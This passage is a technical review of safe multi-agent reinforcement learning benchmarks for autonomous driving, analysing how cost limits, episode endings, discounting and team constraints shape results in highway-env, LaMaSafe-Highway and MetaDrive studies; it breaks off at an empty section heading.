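They also prove that ending episodes early can replace a cost limit. If the episode ends as soon as the total cost exceeds the limit, and the final reward is low enough, the best policy is the same as in the constrained problem. Suppose careful driving earns 10 and reckless driving earns 14 before it breaks the limit. Any final reward below −4 makes careful driving better, while a final reward of 0 leaves reckless driving ahead. The proof assumes an environment without randomness, where a policy can be certain of staying within the limit. In random traffic, every moving car has some chance of crashing, so a very low final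 reward could train cars to stay parked.

Ending an episode early also leaves out any harm that would have followed, so a scrape between two cars and the start of a ten-car pile-up both count as one failed episode. Milosevic and colleagues prove a related result for a score based on the probability of surviving without a violation. Even in a problem with two states and two actions, that score can stay the same while the total cost grows without bound.

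One version of their algorithm stops crediting reward after a violation but keeps the simulation running, which they call virtual termination. This suggests a sensible design for a benchmark, in which the simulator continues after a crash and records when each crash began. Researchers who prefer early endings can then cut the data at that point. If the simulator ends the episode instead, researchers can't recover what would have happened next.

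### When crashing becomes the cheaper option

*Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2021) repeats a warning from earlier work that penalties can teach an agent to end the episode as soon as possible. A Lagrange multiplier can create this incentive partway through training.

Suppose a car in dense traffic has 40 steps left. At each step it earns a reward of 0.5 and incurs a graded cost of 0.3 for being close to other vehicles. Driving on adds a reward of 20 and a cost of 12. Crashing immediately adds a cost of 5 and ends the episode. With a multiplier of $\lambda$, the two choices are worth

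$$20-12\lambda\quad\text{and}\quad -5\lambda.$$

Crashing becomes the better choice once the multiplier $\lambda$ exceeds about 2.9. If the cost limit is well below 12, $\lambda$ keeps rising while the car drives normally and may well pass 2.9. The developer can keep crashing from becoming the better choice by setting the collision cost above the total graded cost the car could still incur, which is 12 here.

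Roy and colleagues compare the cost limit with the average cost per step instead of the total per episode, so an episode doesn't look safe merely because it was short. But their policy still learns from a discounted sum of future costs, so averaging probably weakens the incentive to end episodes early without removing it.

The lost reward has the opposite effect, but it shrinks as the episode nears its end. If the reward contains no crash penalty, a car that earns 0.5 per step loses 20 by crashing with 40 steps left and only 1 by crashing with two steps left.

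### Running out of time

An episode that stops because 50 steps have passed is different from one that stops in a crash. The car is still on the road and would have gone on collecting reward and cost. Training code has to treat the two cases differently when it estimates future cost. As Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, explain for rewards, the estimate should stop at a real ending but continue past a time limit. The same rule for costs gives the training target

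$$y_t=\begin{cases}c_t & \text{if the car crashed or arrived,}\\ c_t+\gamma V_C(s_{t+1}) & \text{otherwise, including at a time limit,}\end{cases}$$

where $V_C$ is the estimate of future cost.

Suppose a car is following too closely when time runs out, with no cost at that step but an expected future cost of 3. The correct target is $0.99\times 3=2.97$. If the program treats the time limit as a real ending, the target is 0, and the network learns that tailgating there is harmless. In other episodes, the car reaches the same spot earlier and the target is close to 3. Unless time is one of its inputs, the network can't distinguish the two cases, so it learns an average that is wrong for both.

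Gymnasium has separate flags for final states and time limits because an algorithm that treats a time limit as a final state will underestimate both future reward and future cost. MetaDrive's `truncate_as_terminate` option turns on both flags when time runs out, and MetaDrive's developers advise against using it. Zheng and Gu's algorithms use a single ending signal, so turning it on at the time limit causes the same underestimates.

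For tasks with a real deadline, Pardo and colleagues recommend stopping the estimate at the deadline and adding the remaining time to the observation. Their example is a car stuck in a slow queue, nine places from its exit. The only reward is for reaching the exit. Staying in the queue moves the car forward half the time, while overtaking moves it forward 80% of the time but carries a 10% risk of a collision. Waiting takes 18 steps on average. If the remaining 10% of overtaking attempts leave the car where it was, a car that always overtakes reaches the exit only about 35% of the time, even with no deadline.

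When the policy could observe the remaining time, it learned to adjust how often it overtook. Pardo and colleagues point out that such a policy may take more risks as the deadline approaches. In a driving benchmark, the time limit usually exists only to start fresh episodes. In that case, it is better to avoid teaching this behavior by continuing the estimate past the limit and leaving the remaining time out of the observation.

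### From a tolerated rate to a limit

Published cost limits can be hard to interpret. Sun and colleagues used limits of 25 and 50 in two navigation tasks and 0.1 in an apple-collecting game. Only the last has an obvious meaning. Hitting a bomb has a cost of 1, so the limit allows one hit in every ten games. Roy and colleagues mention an earlier project whose researchers had to run an unconstrained algorithm to find typical costs before choosing limits to match.

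They suggest setting the limit from how often an event is acceptable. If a crash costs 5, ends the episode and is acceptable in 2% of episodes, the undiscounted limit is $5\times 0.02=0.1$. For something that can happen at many steps, such as driving too close, each such step can have a cost of 1. Accepting it on 2% of the steps in a 50-step episode then gives an undiscounted limit of 1.

An algorithm that discounts costs needs a smaller number. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) gives the conversion

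$$d=d_{\text{rate}}\,\frac{1-\gamma^N}{1-\gamma},$$

where $d_{\text{rate}}$ is the tolerated share of steps and $N$ is the length of the episode. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $N=50$, the fraction is about 39.5, so a 2% rate gives a limit of 0.79.

*Feasible Actor-Critic* drops the $\gamma^N$ term for long episodes, so a tolerated rate of 10% gives a limit of $0.1/(1-0.99)=10$. Driving episodes are often too short for this shortcut. In the 50-step example, it would give a limit of 2 instead of 0.79, which would let the car drive too close on about 5% of steps. The formula also assumes that events are spread evenly over the episode, but conflicts at a junction tend to happen when the cars reach the crossing.

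Running an unconstrained algorithm is still a useful check on the chosen limit. Sun and colleagues call a constraint loose if the best unconstrained policy already satisfies it. If ordinary training gives an expected cost of 0.3, a limit of 0.5 doesn't test whether a safe algorithm can do anything more.

The average also doesn't show how the cost is distributed across episodes. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) gives the example of a policy with no cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its average is 10, well below the limit of 25 used in the paper's robot tasks. The policy at the start of this section has this distribution if every crash leads to 20 charges of 5. Under that rule, a limit of 25 would allow a crash in a quarter of all episodes.

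MASA, the safe-learning library, checks each episode instead. MASA's *Constrained Markov Decision Process (CMDP)* describes a monitor that adds up an episode's undiscounted cost and records whether the total stayed within a limit, which is 20 by default. For the same policy, the monitor would report that 10% of episodes broke the limit, even though the average cost is half the limit. It also marks individual steps as violations, but only if the step's cost is at least 0.5, so a near miss with a cost of 0.4 adds to the total but isn't marked as a violation.

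### Discounted limits and undiscounted scores

With a discount factor of 0.99, a collision that costs 5 and happens 50 steps later is worth

$$5\times 0.99^{50}\approx 3.03.$$

Suppose a developer wants to allow crashes in 10% of episodes and sets the limit at 0.5, but the algorithm compares this limit with a discounted cost. If crashes happen at step 50, the limit allows a crash rate of about 16.5%. If they happen at step 100, each crash adds only 1.83 to the discounted cost, and the allowed rate rises to about 27%. A policy could therefore meet the limit by crashing later instead of less often.

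The number of decisions per second also matters, because discounting applies to each step. At one decision per second, a crash 50 seconds away is worth 3.03. At five decisions per second, the same crash is 250 steps away and worth about 0.41. Raising the discount factor to about 0.998 restores the original value.

*Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) states that cost limits and cost estimates must be on the same scale, and notes that many safe-learning tasks define the limit as an undiscounted total. The implementations in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* train their value estimates on discounted costs but evaluate policies on undiscounted totals. This does little harm if the multiplier responds to the undiscounted total, but if it responds to the discounted estimate, a policy can satisfy the limit in training and exceed it in evaluation.

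Zheng and Gu's Q-learning algorithm instead compares the limit with the estimated discounted cost from the current moment onwards. It does this at every decision, ignoring costs the car has already incurred. With a graded cost, a car could pass every comparison and still finish with an undiscounted total well above the limit. A paper should therefore give the discount factor and the point from which costs are counted, along with the limit.

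### One limit or several

Wang and colleagues' motorway benchmark assigns a cost of 5 to each collision and 1 to each traffic violation. If both count towards one limit, a collision uses as much of it as five violations. The table compares policies under a combined cost limit of 0.5 per episode, and under separate limits of 2 collisions and 50 violations per 100 episodes.

| Collisions per 100 episodes | Violations per 100 episodes | Average cost | Combined limit | Separate limits |
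|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0.5 | Met | Met |
| 2 | 40 | 0.5 | Met | Met |
| 10 | 0 | 0.5 | Met | Broken |

The policy in the last row obeys every traffic rule but crashes in one episode out of ten. Training may well favour it. If forcing a way into small gaps earns an extra reward of 8 per collision, that is 1.6 per unit of cost. If speeding earns an extra 0.5 per violation, that is only 0.5 per unit. A policy with one shared allowance would then earn the most reward by not speeding and using the allowance on collisions.

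Raising the collision cost makes this trade less attractive, but the developer must then choose weights by hand again. Roy and colleagues tested how hard that is using a video-game character that had to reach a goal while meeting up to three other requirements, such as staying out of lava 99% of the time. They added a penalty for each requirement to the reward and tried seven sizes of each. With two requirements, only 2 of 49 combinations produced a policy that met both and still did the main task well. With three, none of the 343 did.

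Separate limits, each with its own multiplier, avoid that search but complicate training. If a requirement takes a long time to learn, its multiplier can grow so large that training becomes unstable. Roy and colleagues therefore scale the weights on the reward and all the costs to add up to 1. This can leave the main task with almost no weight, so they add success at the main task as another requirement. Rare events also make the multipliers fluctuate. At a crash rate of 2%, for example, a batch of 100 episodes will often contain anywhere from zero to four crashes, and the crash multiplier will rise and fall with that count.

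A combined limit on two kinds of cost is reasonable if people would accept more of one in exchange for less of the other. For example, seconds spent too close to the car in front and seconds spent too close to the car behind could share a limit. Collisions and minor rule violations should have separate limits, and the results should list them separately. Wang and colleagues' evaluation counts each violation of a constraint as one unit, so if one constraint covers both collisions and lane discipline, the total doesn't show whether the cars collided or broke lane rules.

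### Limits for a team

A limit on the team's total cost lets one car crash more often if the others crash less, and a larger team lets that car crash more often still. Suppose each car may crash in 2% of episodes and each crash has a cost of 5. The individual limit is then 0.1 and the team limit for five cars is 0.5, so one car can crash in 10% of episodes if the other four never do.

If a developer adds five more cars but keeps the team limit at 0.5, the task becomes stricter because the average car may crash in only 1% of episodes. Doubling the limit to 1 keeps the average allowance the same, but a single dangerous car can then crash in 20% of episodes without breaking the limit. Individual limits of 0.1 avoid both problems, though the developer may still have to adjust them if the extra cars make the road more crowded.

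The mix of vehicles also affects the team's total cost. If every learned car in a collision receives a cost of 5, a crash between two learned cars adds 10 to the total, while one between a learned car and a background vehicle adds 5. Replacing background vehicles with learned ones can therefore double the team cost even if the number of crashes stays the same.

If the first crash ends the episode for everyone, larger teams have shorter episodes on average. If each car has an independent 2% chance of crashing during an episode, about 10% of episodes contain a crash with five cars and about 18% with ten. Stopping early reduces the graded costs because the surviving cars have less time to incur them.

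In simulators that replace finished cars, the limit should apply to each car's trip instead of the whole run. In MetaDrive's multi-agent tasks, for example, new cars keep arriving until the run reaches its set length, and the run then continues until the remaining cars finish. A run set to 1,000 steps can therefore last almost 2,000.

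## Safety benchmarks built on highway-env

At least three published benchmarks adapt highway-env, or a very similar simulator, for safe multi-agent learning. Zheng and Gu built an early one in 2024, with two cars driven by learned policies and a cost for collisions. In 2026, Wang and colleagues published LaMaSafe-Highway, which has five such cars and adds a cost for breaking traffic rules. The same year, Zhu and colleagues built one with six such cars at a junction and a cost for coming close to a collision.

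### Two cars and a finish line

In Zheng and Gu's benchmark, one car is always the leader and the other always the follower. The leader chooses its action first and the follower chooses its own in response, but both cars then move at the same time.

| Task | Leader | Follower | What the policies control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge | Starts on the main road | Joins from a side road that ends in an obstacle | Five manoeuvres |
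| Roundabout | Enters from the west, leaves to the north | Enters from the south, leaves to the north | Five manoeuvres |
| Junction | Drives from south to north | Drives from west to east | Throttle |
| Racetrack | Starts beside the follower | Starts beside the leader | Steering, at constant speed |

The five manoeuvres are changing lane to the left or right, speeding up, slowing down and carrying on.

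Every task brings the cars into conflict early. In the merge, random noise in the starting positions and speeds can lead to a collision if neither car adjusts. In the roundabout, the two cars are on a collision course unless one changes speed or lane. The junction has no traffic lights, and the two routes cross in the middle, whereas the default routes in highway-env's own multi-agent junction may not cross. On the racetrack, the cars can't slow down, so they have to steer to avoid each other.

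Outside the racetrack, a car earns a reward of 2 for keeping its speed between 8 and 12 (presumably metres per second). The first car across the finish line earns 10 and the second earns 5. A car that collides incurs a cost of 5. The racetrack has no finish line. Its reward is highest at the centre of the lane and falls to zero off the road.

These prizes encourage risk. Suppose a car can either yield and finish second, or race and finish first unless it crashes. If we ignore the speed reward and assume that a crash ends the trip, yielding earns 5 and racing earns $10(1-p)$ on average, where $p$ is the probability of a crash. Racing is better whenever $p$ is below one half. Subtracting 5 from the reward for a crash lowers that threshold only to one third. Slowing down to yield may also lose the car its speed reward. If the environment gives that reward at every step, the car loses 6 over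 three steps below 8 metres per second, more than the difference between the two prizes. A policy that maximises this reward alone would therefore take risks that few drivers would accept, so a safety constraint would change how it drives.

### How the leader and follower choose

The fixed order comes from the Stackelberg model in game theory, in which one player commits to a move and the other responds. Zheng and Gu use this model in two algorithms. One of them, Constrained Stackelberg Q-learning (CSQ), is for the merge and the roundabout, where each car has only five possible actions.

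For each of the leader's actions, CSQ predicts the follower's best response. It rules out any action whose expected future cost for the leader exceeds the leader's limit, then picks the remaining action with the highest expected reward. The follower then chooses its best action within its own limit. The table gives an invented example for the merge, with a cost limit of 0.5.

| Leader's action | Predicted response | Leader's expected reward | Leader's expected cost | Within the limit? |
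|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up | Speed up | 14 | 1.5 | No |
| Carry on | Slow down | 12 | 0.2 | Yes |
| Slow down | Speed up | 8 | 0.1 | Yes |

CSQ carries on. Bi-AC (bi-level actor-critic), an earlier method with the same order of decisions but no cost limits, would tend to speed up. Comparing the two is therefore a fairly direct test of the constraint.

The leader can make this prediction only because it has access to the follower's estimates of future reward. That is reasonable for two cars running the same company's software, but not for unrelated cars on a road. The method also needs much more computation as cars are added, because it checks every combination of actions. Two cars have 25 combinations, and five cars would have 3,125.

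For the junction and racetrack, Zheng and Gu use CS-MADDPG, which replaces the search with a policy network for each car. Each network receives its own car's observation, and the follower's network also receives the leader's action. Each car has a Lagrange multiplier. During training, the leader's update also accounts for how its action affects the follower's response, so the leader can learn to slow down if that makes the follower's merge safer.

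All the paper's experiments use two cars, but it suggests two ways to add more. Several leaders could choose together, then several followers, or the cars could choose one at a time, each seeing all the earlier choices.

### Results against Bi-AC, MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian

In the merge, CSQ had no collisions after training converged, while Bi-AC still had a collision rate of about 10%. CSQ also earned more reward, and its results fluctuated less. The leader usually accelerated and made room for the follower. The roundabout results were similar. The leader often took the shorter inner lane and forced the follower to the outside.

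These rates come from training curves. Zheng and Gu don't report separate test episodes after training, so there is no sample size for judging how close the true collision rate is to zero. Still, a gap of ten percentage points between two otherwise similar methods is reasonable evidence that the safety cost made the merge safer.

On the tasks with continuous control, the comparison includes MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, the constrained algorithms introduced at the start.

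| Task | Reward of CS-MADDPG | Safety of CS-MADDPG |
|---|---|---|
| Junction | Very close to MACPO's | Slightly better than MACPO's |
| Racetrack | Several times that of the other algorithms | The other algorithms did not reach a very high safety rate |

At the junction, CS-MADDPG also converged faster. But the results there do not fully support the claim in the paper's abstract that the new algorithms outperform MACPO and the other baselines on both reward and safety.

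The racetrack result is more impressive, but it is hard to interpret because the follower sees the leader's action before choosing its own. Zheng and Gu attribute the good result to this, because it lets the follower react sooner. In their original form, MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian have each car choose from its own observation. If the leader suddenly steers left, CS-MADDPG's follower can respond in the same step, whereas a car trained with MACPO sees the result one step later. The experiment therefore varies both the training algorithm and the information available to the cars. Adding the leader's action to the second car's observation in MACPO would separate the two effects.

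Rewards cause a similar problem. MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian were designed for agents that share one reward, but here each car has its own. If MACPO is run on the sum of the two rewards, the finishing prizes total 15 whichever car wins, so the cars have no reason to race. With CS-MADDPG, each car gains 5 by going first. The paper does not state which reward the baselines received, so their safety rates may reflect a different incentive as well as a different algorithm.

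A fixed order can also improve safety even when the cost limit contributes little. At the junction, the leader went first in most episodes, so a hand-written rule that always makes the follower wait might do nearly as well. Including that rule as a baseline would show how much easier the task becomes once the cars have assigned roles. Swapping the roles after training would show whether the policies still work when the order changes.

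### Missing settings

The paper gives no values for $d_1$ and $d_2$, the two cars' cost limits, so readers can't tell how strict the constraint was. Ignoring discounting, Bi-AC's 10% collision rate would have met a limit above about 0.5 but not one near zero.

The paper also does not state how many random seeds it used. Its appendix contains no experimental settings, only a proof that the learned reward estimates converge. The proof assumes that training tries every action in every state infinitely often, and that both cars always have a safe action available. A car travelling at 10 metres per second may have no safe action when it is two metres from an obstacle, and CSQ's published pseudocode gives no fallback for that situation.

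Zheng and Gu also leave unclear whether a collision lowers the reward. They mention the "penalty cost of 5" alongside the rewards, and describe collision penalties as part of the racetrack's reward mechanism. If the penalty is in both the reward and the cost, the constrained algorithms count each collision twice. If it is only in the cost, Bi-AC receives no direct signal that collisions are bad, which makes its 10% rate less surprising. The paper also applies the penalty to "the colliding vehicle" in its general description, but to both cars in its description of the junction.

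The instructions on the project's code page, SafeRL-Lab's *Safe MARL in Autonomous Driving*, don't answer these questions. Users define the training settings in one file and the environment settings in another, with a separate pair for each experiment. Anyone reproducing the results should record the limits, seeds and reward terms from both files, because neither the paper nor the instructions list them. SafeRL-Lab also presents results for a fifth task, on a motorway, but warns that the software does not yet support it because of a version conflict.

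### Five cars and the Highway Code

LaMaSafe-Highway is one of three environments in a benchmark for safety rules written in ordinary language, alongside a grid world and a set of robot navigation tasks. Wang and colleagues don't name the simulator it uses, but its multi-lane road and its reward for driving at 20 to 30 metres per second match those of highway-env's standard motorway.

Five controlled cars share the road with five background vehicles for 50 steps. The constraints come from rules 264, 265, 267 and 268 of the UK Highway Code, which concern lane use and overtaking on motorways. Under rule 264, for example, drivers should keep to the left-hand lane unless overtaking. Breaking a rule has a cost of 1, and a collision has a cost of 5.

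A collision does not end the episode, so the other cars can practise driving after an accident. The paper does not specify whether a crashed car incurs the cost once or at every remaining step.

Each car earns 0.2 for every step without a crash and up to 0.8 more for speed, so the five cars can earn at most 250 in an episode. A crash reduces the reward by 0.2 at that step, plus whatever the car loses by slowing down, and breaking a traffic rule doesn't reduce it at all. The reward therefore gives an algorithm that ignores the cost little incentive to drive carefully.

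### Predicting costs from text

The environment detects when a car crashes or breaks a rule, but Wang and colleagues use that information only to evaluate trained policies. During training, their method, SMALL, estimates the cost from a written rule and a written description of each car's surroundings.

A large language model first condenses the rule into one clear sentence. A smaller model based on BERT then converts the sentence into a vector, a list of numbers representing its meaning. The researchers fine-tune this smaller model on groups of three rules, two with similar meanings and one unrelated, so that similar rules get similar vectors.

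At each step, a hand-written program turns the car's numerical observation into a short description, such as the lane it is in and the distance to the car ahead. The BERT-based model converts this description into a vector too. SMALL then calculates how similar the two vectors are, which indicates whether the rule is relevant to the situation. Another language model, Qwen3-0.6B, reads the rule and the description and decides whether the car has broken the rule. The predicted cost for car $i$ is

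$$\hat c_t^i=v_t^i\,\max(0,\ s_t^i),$$

where $v_t^i$ is 1 if the language model detects a violation and 0 otherwise, and $s_t^i$ is a score based on the similarity. For the rule about keeping left, the results might look like this.

| Situation | Violation detected | Similarity score | Predicted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the right-hand lane with an empty road | Yes | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| In the right-hand lane, overtaking | No | 0.8 | 0 |
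| In the right-hand lane, with a description mostly about a distant car | Yes | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Both violations in the table are equally serious, but one has seven times the predicted cost of the other because its description is closer to the wording of the rule. This makes the cost limit hard to interpret. A limit of 0.7 would allow one step of the violation in the top row or seven steps of the one in the bottom row. The paper lets the user choose the limit and doesn't report the value used in the experiments.

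Training also discards the weights in the environment's cost function, which are 5 for a collision and 1 for a lane violation. If the score can't exceed 1, as is normal for this similarity measure, the cost of a collision in training is at most 1. A policy may therefore learn to treat a collision and a lane violation as equally bad.

SMALL combines these costs with MAPPO or HAPPO, two unconstrained algorithms, by applying a Lagrange multiplier to the total predicted cost for all five cars. With one query per car per step, the language model checks for violations 250 times per episode, which is probably one reason for choosing a small model. An earlier version by Wang and colleagues, from May 2024, used Llama3-8B, which has more than ten times as many parameters.

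Most driving breaks no rule, so even a model that rarely flags legal driving can produce many false flags. Suppose cars break a rule in 40 out of 1,000 observations. A model that detects 90% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of legal driving would flag 36 observations correctly and 48 wrongly. More than half of the penalties would then be for legal driving, and a rising multiplier would discourage it. Wang and colleagues do not report how often the model's decisions on the motorway agree with the environment's record, although the benchmark provides what is needed to check this.

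The program that writes the descriptions is another weak point. If a description omits that the left-hand lane is free, the language model can't determine whether the car should move back. The researchers acknowledge that this program is hand-built and could fail if the observation format changes. SMALL saves developers from writing a cost function for every rule, but they still have to decide which facts the rules might need.

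### What LaMaSafe-Highway found

With SMALL, the cars violated each of the four rules less often than with ordinary MAPPO or HAPPO. Violations did not fall to zero, but the reductions were especially large for rules 264 and 267. In some cases the reward fell by about 10–15%. The results are averages over three random seeds.

That loss of reward could mean only a small change in speed. Suppose the five cars would otherwise earn 200 out of 250 without crashing, which corresponds to an average speed of 27.5 metres per second. Losing 10–15% of that reward is equivalent to driving 1 to 1.5 metres per second slower. That seems worthwhile for a large reduction in violations, although the average reward alone can't show whether all the cars slowed slightly or a few got stuck.

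The comparison is weaker than it looks because MAPPO and HAPPO were not trained to satisfy the constraints. They received the vector for the rule as an extra input, but no cost for violating it. The experiment therefore shows that some form of penalty reduces violations compared with none, but not how much safety is lost by predicting the cost from text instead of using the true one.

MAPPO-Lagrangian trained on the environment's own costs would be the obvious comparison. If SMALL performed nearly as well, the predicted costs would be good enough for these rules. The 2024 version of the paper included MAPPO-Lagrangian and a constrained version of HAPPO as baselines, but had no motorway task.

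Wang and colleagues also tested which parts of SMALL mattered, using two simulated legged robots instead of cars. The robots had to reach target positions while avoiding hazards.

| Version | Reward | Violation cost |
|---|---|---|
| HAPPO without predicted costs | 12.5 | 22.4 |
| Full method with HAPPO | 11.6 | 5.8 |
| Random vectors in place of the rule | 13.9 | 34.5 |
| No fine-tuning of the BERT-based model | 6.3 | 10.5 |
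| No hand-written descriptions | 7.9 | 9.6 |
| No language model to detect violations | 12.5 | 10.8 |
| No violation decision in the cost formula | 5.1 | 4.8 |

Replacing the rule with random vectors removed the benefit, so the method uses the content of the rule. Removing either fine-tuning or the descriptions also reduced the reward and increased the cost. The last two rows are puzzling because both changes seem to leave the similarity score as the only basis for the cost, yet the second-to-last version kept its reward and had more than twice the cost of the last. The paper attributes the low reward in the last row to overcautious behaviour, but doesn't explain why the version above it avoided this problem.

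The motorway results also provide little evidence about rules that conflict, because the four rules were tested separately. For example, a driver might have to choose between staying in the wrong lane and making a risky move back. Testing two rules at once, with a separate limit for each, would make the benchmark more demanding and closer to ordinary driving.

### Six cars at a junction

Zhu and colleagues' junction has no traffic lights, and their main driving experiment uses six controlled cars. Each car has its own policy and chooses its actions based on local observations. The cars approach from different directions and have to determine which one goes first without assigned roles.

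Their cost rises before any collision. It adds up the shortfall in time to collision for every pair of cars that are close together, using the formula discussed earlier. With six cars there are 15 pairs to check, compared with one in Zheng and Gu's tasks.

The paper gives the distance threshold, time threshold and weight only as symbols, but the cost can be zero or positive depending on their values. If three nearby pairs each have a time to collision of 3 seconds, the cost is zero with a time threshold of 2 seconds, but 0.3 with a threshold of 4 seconds and a weight of 0.1. The environment description also omits the reward function, the episode length and the number of background vehicles, so other researchers could follow it closely and still build a different task.

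Starting positions are a particular concern with six cars. At highway-env's standard multi-agent junction, adding a fifth and a sixth controlled car nearly always removes the first two from the road. The removed cars stay in the list of controlled vehicles, so a cost calculated from that list could include danger between a car on the road and one that has been removed. Zhu and colleagues may well have rewritten the placement code, but they don't describe it. Anyone rebuilding the environment can check for this problem by counting the vehicles on the road after each reset.

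Across all their environments, Zhu and colleagues use four constrained algorithms, including MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, but they report junction results for only one of them, WCMASAC (worst-case multi-agent soft actor-critic). WCMASAC limits the average cost of the highest-cost outcomes rather than the average cost of all outcomes.

The paper gives no undisturbed results for the junction, so it doesn't establish how safely WCMASAC normally drives there. Its table of undisturbed costs is for a task with two robot hands, where the average ranged from 0 for MAPPO-Lagrangian to 66.1 for MACPO, and doesn't indicate how the algorithms would rank in traffic. In the paper's experiments, a low cost in undisturbed tests did not ensure a low cost when the agents' observations were disturbed.

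### Why the scores can't be ranked together

| | Zheng and Gu | LaMaSafe-Highway | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | Merge, roundabout, junction and racetrack | Motorway | Junction |
| Controlled cars | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Background vehicles | Not stated | 5 | Not stated |
| Order of decisions | Leader, then follower | Simultaneous | Simultaneous |
| Cost in the environment | 5 for a collision | 5 for a collision, 1 for a rule violation | Shortfall in time to collision for nearby pairs |
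| Cost used in training | Collision cost | Predicted from text | Time-to-collision cost |
| Effect of a collision on the episode | Not stated | Continues | Not stated |
| Cost limit | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Constrained algorithms with driving results | CSQ, CS-MADDPG, MACPO, MAPPO-Lagrangian | SMALL with MAPPO or HAPPO | WCMASAC |

The three costs can rank the same episodes differently. The next table shows this for three possible behaviours of two learned cars on a motorway. The example uses thresholds of 20 metres and 4 seconds and a weight of 1 for the time-to-collision cost. It assumes that a collision counts once for each car involved, and that the time-to-collision cost applies only to the final step before contact.

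| Episode | Collision cost only | LaMaSafe-Highway cost | Time-to-collision cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten steps with a time to collision of 2 seconds, but no contact | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Ten steps in the overtaking lane with nobody to overtake | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| A sudden sideways collision | 10 | 10 | 4 |

The collision cost ranks the crash as the worst episode. LaMaSafe-Highway's cost gives the crash the same total as ten steps in the wrong lane. The time-to-collision cost is five times as high for the near miss as for the crash. Wang and colleagues count every violation as 1 in their published scores, so the crash would score at most 2, while staying in the wrong lane would score 10.

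Dividing by the number of cars or steps wouldn't solve this. A cost of 0.1 per car per step could mean a collision every 50 steps in one benchmark and a car breaking a lane rule for a tenth of its journey in another. The tasks also expose cars to different amounts of danger. A car in the merge has one conflict to resolve, but a car at the six-car junction may meet five others within a few seconds.

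The published results don't share a baseline either, because no constrained algorithm has driving results in more than one of the three papers. MAPPO-Lagrangian would be a good first baseline because it works with any numerical cost. Researchers could train it in all three environments with stated cost limits and record collisions, rule violations and near misses separately.

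## Adaptations of MetaDrive and CARLA

MetaDrive, which builds roads at random from standard pieces, has had both safety costs and multi-agent driving since 2021, but in separate tasks. In *MetaDrive*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2021) introduced a task in which one learned car incurs a cost for collisions, and a set of tasks in which up to 40 learned cars share the road. They measured cost in the single-car task and the share of cars that reached their destinations in the multi-agent tasks. They didn't train a constrained algorithm on the multi-agent tasks.

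### Two halves of a benchmark

In the safe task, the car drives past cones, barriers and broken-down vehicles as well as background traffic. Each step with a collision adds 1 to the cost, and the car can drive on afterwards. Li and colleagues set a cost limit of 1 per episode and tested the trained policies.

| Method | Reward | Cost | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, cost subtracted from the reward | 327 | 3.38 | 80% |
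| SAC with a Lagrange multiplier | 324 | 1.90 | 71% |
| PPO, cost subtracted from the reward | 197 | 3.33 | 21% |
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 270 | 1.82 | 48% |
| CPO | 194 | 1.71 | 21% |

SAC and PPO are standard learning algorithms, and CPO is the single-agent method that MACPO extends. The multipliers cut the cost by almost half, but none of the three constrained methods met the limit of 1 in these tests. SAC with a multiplier did meet it during training, according to the paper. Unfamiliar roads probably explain some of the difference. In a related experiment, policies trained on only a few maps had high costs on new ones, even when their training cost was low. A multi-agent version should therefore also reserve some maps for testing.

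The paper's text mentions five multi-agent tasks, but its results cover six.

| Task | Controlled vehicles at the start | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Roundabout | 40 | Joining and leaving two lanes of traffic |
| Junction | 30 | Two-way traffic and U-turns, with no protected turns |
| Tollgate | 40 | Queuing, then stopping in a gate for three seconds |
| Bottleneck | 20 | Giving way where the road narrows |
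| Parking lot | 10 | Reversing and manoeuvring in a small space |
| Generated map | Not stated | Three random road sections |

MetaDrive ran at 60 frames per second with 40 cars controlled by learned policies, and at 300 with one such car and ten background vehicles. If each frame is one policy step, the multi-agent run produced 2,400 car-steps per second, eight times as many as the single-agent run. In 2021 this speed made dense multi-agent training practical on an ordinary computer, though GPUDrive and PufferDrive are now much faster.

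At the junction, 74% of cars reached their destination when each learned independently with PPO (labelled IPO in the results table, which is also the name of an unrelated constrained algorithm). With CoPO, a method for coordinating self-interested cars, 78% did. In the parking lot, neither method exceeded 21%. Cars could also fail by leaving the road or running out of time, so from the 78% success rate we can infer only that at most 22% crashed.

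### What the current version charges for

MetaDrive's documentation, which shows output from version 0.4.3, prints a cost function that takes one vehicle's identifier and returns that vehicle's cost. The multi-agent tasks build on the same environment class, so every controlled vehicle should get its own cost unless a task replaces the function. The printed code is from the single-agent class, so a developer should check the multi-agent output directly:

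```
obs, rewards, ended, timed_out, info = env.step(actions)
costs = {name: info[name].get("cost") for name in rewards}
```

A missing cost appears here as `None` instead of 0.

The events that incur a cost have changed since the 2021 paper, which lists hitting vehicles, obstacles, pavements and buildings. The current cost function still covers vehicles and obstacles and adds leaving the road, but it has no separate check for pavements or buildings. This matters most at the tollgate, where the booths count as buildings. If that task uses the standard function, a car that drives into a booth ends its episode with a cost of 0.

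Some single-agent studies have also added a cost for speeding, which changes the task. MetaDrive's reward includes a small term for speed, so a speeding cost penalises something the reward encourages, while a collision cost mostly penalises failures. The speeding cost can also be much larger than the other costs. Suppose a policy has an average collision cost of 0.8 and leaves the road in 30% of episodes. With a cost limit of 1, it passes if only collisions count. If leaving the road adds a cost of 1 and ends the episode, the total is 1.1 and the policy fails. If each of 50 steps above the speed limit also adds 1, the total is 51.1, and the policy can reduce almost all of it by slowing down. Papers that define cost in these different ways could therefore report 0.8, 1.1 or 51.1 as "the cost in MetaDrive" for the same policy.

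The rules for ending episodes also affect how strict a cost limit is. In the multi-agent tasks, a vehicle's episode ends when it arrives, leaves the road, hits something or runs out of time, and a new vehicle then replaces it. Every event that the standard function assigns a cost to therefore ends the episode, so no vehicle's total cost can exceed 1. If a developer copied the limit of 1 from the safe task, every policy would satisfy it, including one that crashes every car.

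### Building the constrained version

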